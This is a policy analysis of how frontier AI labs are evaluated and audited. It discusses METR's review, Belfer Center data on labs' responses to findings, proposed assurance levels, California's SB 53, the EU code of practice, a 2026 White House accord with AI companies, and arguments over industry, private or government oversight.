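Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised Anthropic for allowing METR's investigation. METR interviewed staff and saw data on training and computing power, unreleased models' scores, and internal forecasts. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz wanted Congress to see the full evidence, by subpoena if necessary.

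Readers of METR's assessment are much better off than the schools that saw only Evolv's short report, because they know that evidence was redacted and why. They still have to trust METR's interpretation of that evidence, and METR acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations. That is a good reason to give a second evaluator the same access, since two groups that agreed independently would be more convincing than one.

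### Whether labs act on the findings

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence that companies had fixed the problems found by outside testing. The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings in them. They classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under the labs' own published frameworks.

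Of these, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those, or 86 percent, they found no specific and proportionate response. A response counted only if the company had publicly documented a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and attributed it to the finding.

This definition is demanding, so the 86 percent can't be read as the share of problems that companies ignored. A lab may fix a weakness quietly to avoid alerting attackers, or include the fix in a new model without crediting whoever found the problem. If labs had quietly dealt with two-thirds of the 154 findings, about 51 would remain, or more than a quarter of the 179. It's impossible to tell from the public record whether the real number of unaddressed findings is higher or lower. A buyer who wants to know whether a lab fixed a particular weakness usually has to ask the lab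 or test the model again.

The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some documented way, but had taken binding action in only one case. The researchers recommended formal procedures, like those in aviation and drug regulation, for companies to respond to findings and for someone to verify the repairs. Evaluators could start by recording a deadline for each serious finding and publishing whether the company met it, which they could do without revealing how an attack worked.

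### Four levels of assurance

Readers also need to know how much an evaluator had to rely on the company's own statements. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditor can do | Feasibility and recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Judge mainly a particular system, relying heavily on the company's information | Feasible; the best of current practice and a baseline for all frontier AI |
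| AAL-2 | See more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced labs |
| AAL-3 | Take still fewer assumptions for granted, across the relevant systems and procedures | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's ten days with Mythos 5.1 seem to fit the first level. Its autumn work inside Anthropic seems closer to the second, because it covered the company's research as a whole and drew on internal data and interviews. Brundage and colleagues give no date for the higher levels but recommend research and early trials. To rule out deception, an auditor would presumably have to confirm that the tested model was the one the company uses and that nobody had altered the records, which would be hard for a visiting expert with a login.

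The levels would make it harder to pass off a light review as a thorough one, as long as whoever assigns them is independent of both the company and the auditor. Many of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that do such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research. They know the work well, but their employers could also benefit from more demand for it.

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover a lab's security and internal use of AI, because a model can cause harm before the company sells it. They also want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to expire when those conditions change. They warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks if the company adjusts the model or the software around it. The emissions rules for power plants similarly require a plant to retest its software after a significant change. A lab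 that changes its product every week would need automatic monitoring between full audits.

### Laws and voluntary promises

California has gone further than any other American state in turning labs' safety promises into legal duties. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that under the law, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence because they have most of the expertise, while public bodies gain powers to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

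SB 53 makes it risky for a lab to violate its own published policy. As passed, it did not require an independent audit, and a lab can make violations less likely by promising little. Ziosi and colleagues support the approach but want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

Developers can use the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. The code's safety chapter goes further than SB 53 on outside checks. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, with exceptions, such as when a lab has searched for a suitable evaluator without finding one. That exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a lab that searched half-heartedly could also use it.

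The American federal government has relied more on access and agreement. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reported on an executive order that lets the government see powerful models before their public release. A draft allowed 90 days for this, but after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, the signed version allowed 30.

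On 29 September 2026, President Trump and technology executives signed an accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". The companies promised four layers of protection: technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by their boards. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) described the accord as voluntary, with scope for federal legislation later. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

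The accord had no deadlines until early December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that the six signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. By the same date, each is to form an internal safety-monitoring team and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have held a first review by an independent board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

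These deadlines are in an awkward order, because a company can hire its auditor a month before its standards exist. The standards are also internal, so each company may write the criteria that its auditor will apply.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, listed other gaps in the accord, which does not define who is qualified to do an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them, but the gaps are real. A signatory could meet the 31 December deadline for hiring an external auditor by giving a team of specialists months of access to its models and staff, or by paying a firm that helped design its controls to confirm in a week that the right documents exist.

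### Who should do the checking

Published self-assessment costs the public nothing and is done by the people who know the system best. Detailed reports also give outsiders something to criticise, as Anthropic's survey did. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) makes this case for the labs' reports on chemical and biological risks, arguing that they can build trust and let others review the methods. It examines what three of the most detailed reports from spring 2025 included and left out.

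The main objection is that a company can overlook its own mistakes or describe them kindly. Anthropic's August report again supports both sides. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous material, and revised its earlier risk assessment as a result. It deserves credit for publishing this, but it had not noticed the gap during those months, and readers of its earlier assessment could not have discovered it. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the leading labs' frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and a clear statement of who decides.

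Private auditors can see confidential evidence without publishing it, and competition could quickly increase their number. In September 2026, Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each said they expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluating frontier AI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were not yet any standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report, nor a settled way to fund them. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) also called for outside evaluators to provide additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards.

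The objection is that the company can choose a lenient auditor, which the Gujarat experiment showed to be a serious danger. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it benefits commercially when they believe AI is safe. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported that specialists question both the field's independence and the state of the science, and even a fully independent auditor can't make up for a poor test.

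Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind favours an industry standards body, which could settle some questions the accord leaves open, such as who counts as a qualified evaluator and what a report must contain. It could also replace a test as soon as models scored near the maximum on it, long before a legislature could act. Companies may share more information with a body they trust.

But the companies that supply its money and expertise would probably influence the standards they have to meet. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry association of the leading labs, supports third-party assessments "where appropriate". If a lab could decide when an assessment was appropriate, it could easily avoid one. Brundage and colleagues recommend a non-profit to oversee the auditors, similar to the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. This would be a compromise, since the government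 would have to approve the non-profit's standards.

Only a government can force a lab to open its records or stop a dangerous project. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed such powers in the November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His plan would require frontier labs to carry out risk assessments, accept outside testing and admit evaluators. The government could block risky training, and a lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The Belfer Center's results are the best argument for binding powers, because there is so little public evidence of voluntary responses.

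Sacks called this plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors. The suspicion is fair, because Anthropic could afford compliance costs that might put a newcomer out of business. Amodei's rules would apply to frontier labs, so most small companies would be exempt at first, but a company would become subject to them just as it caught up with the leaders. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by basing the requirements on a model's capabilities and funding the tests with a levy based on revenue. Even if Sacks is right, a government test could still be accurate, and a rule that benefits its author can still prevent harm.

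A government agency that tests models needs staff who can keep up with the labs, and it may come under pressure to approve a model that the country wants for economic or military reasons. It also does harm if it blocks a project on weak evidence, but it may act too late if it waits for proof of danger. With 30 days to examine a model, it could run far more tests than METR did in ten business days, but there would still be the same limits on what clean results can show.

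Critics, including Aswad in *Just Security*, warn of false comfort. A modest test can do harm if people rely on it too much, for example if a hospital drops its own checks because a lab has passed an audit that didn't cover medical use. This objection is strongest against the December pledge, because the public will soon be able to read that six companies have hired auditors but won't know what those auditors may examine or publish. It is weaker against METR's review of the 16-person survey, because METR told readers plainly that Anthropic's evidence fell short.
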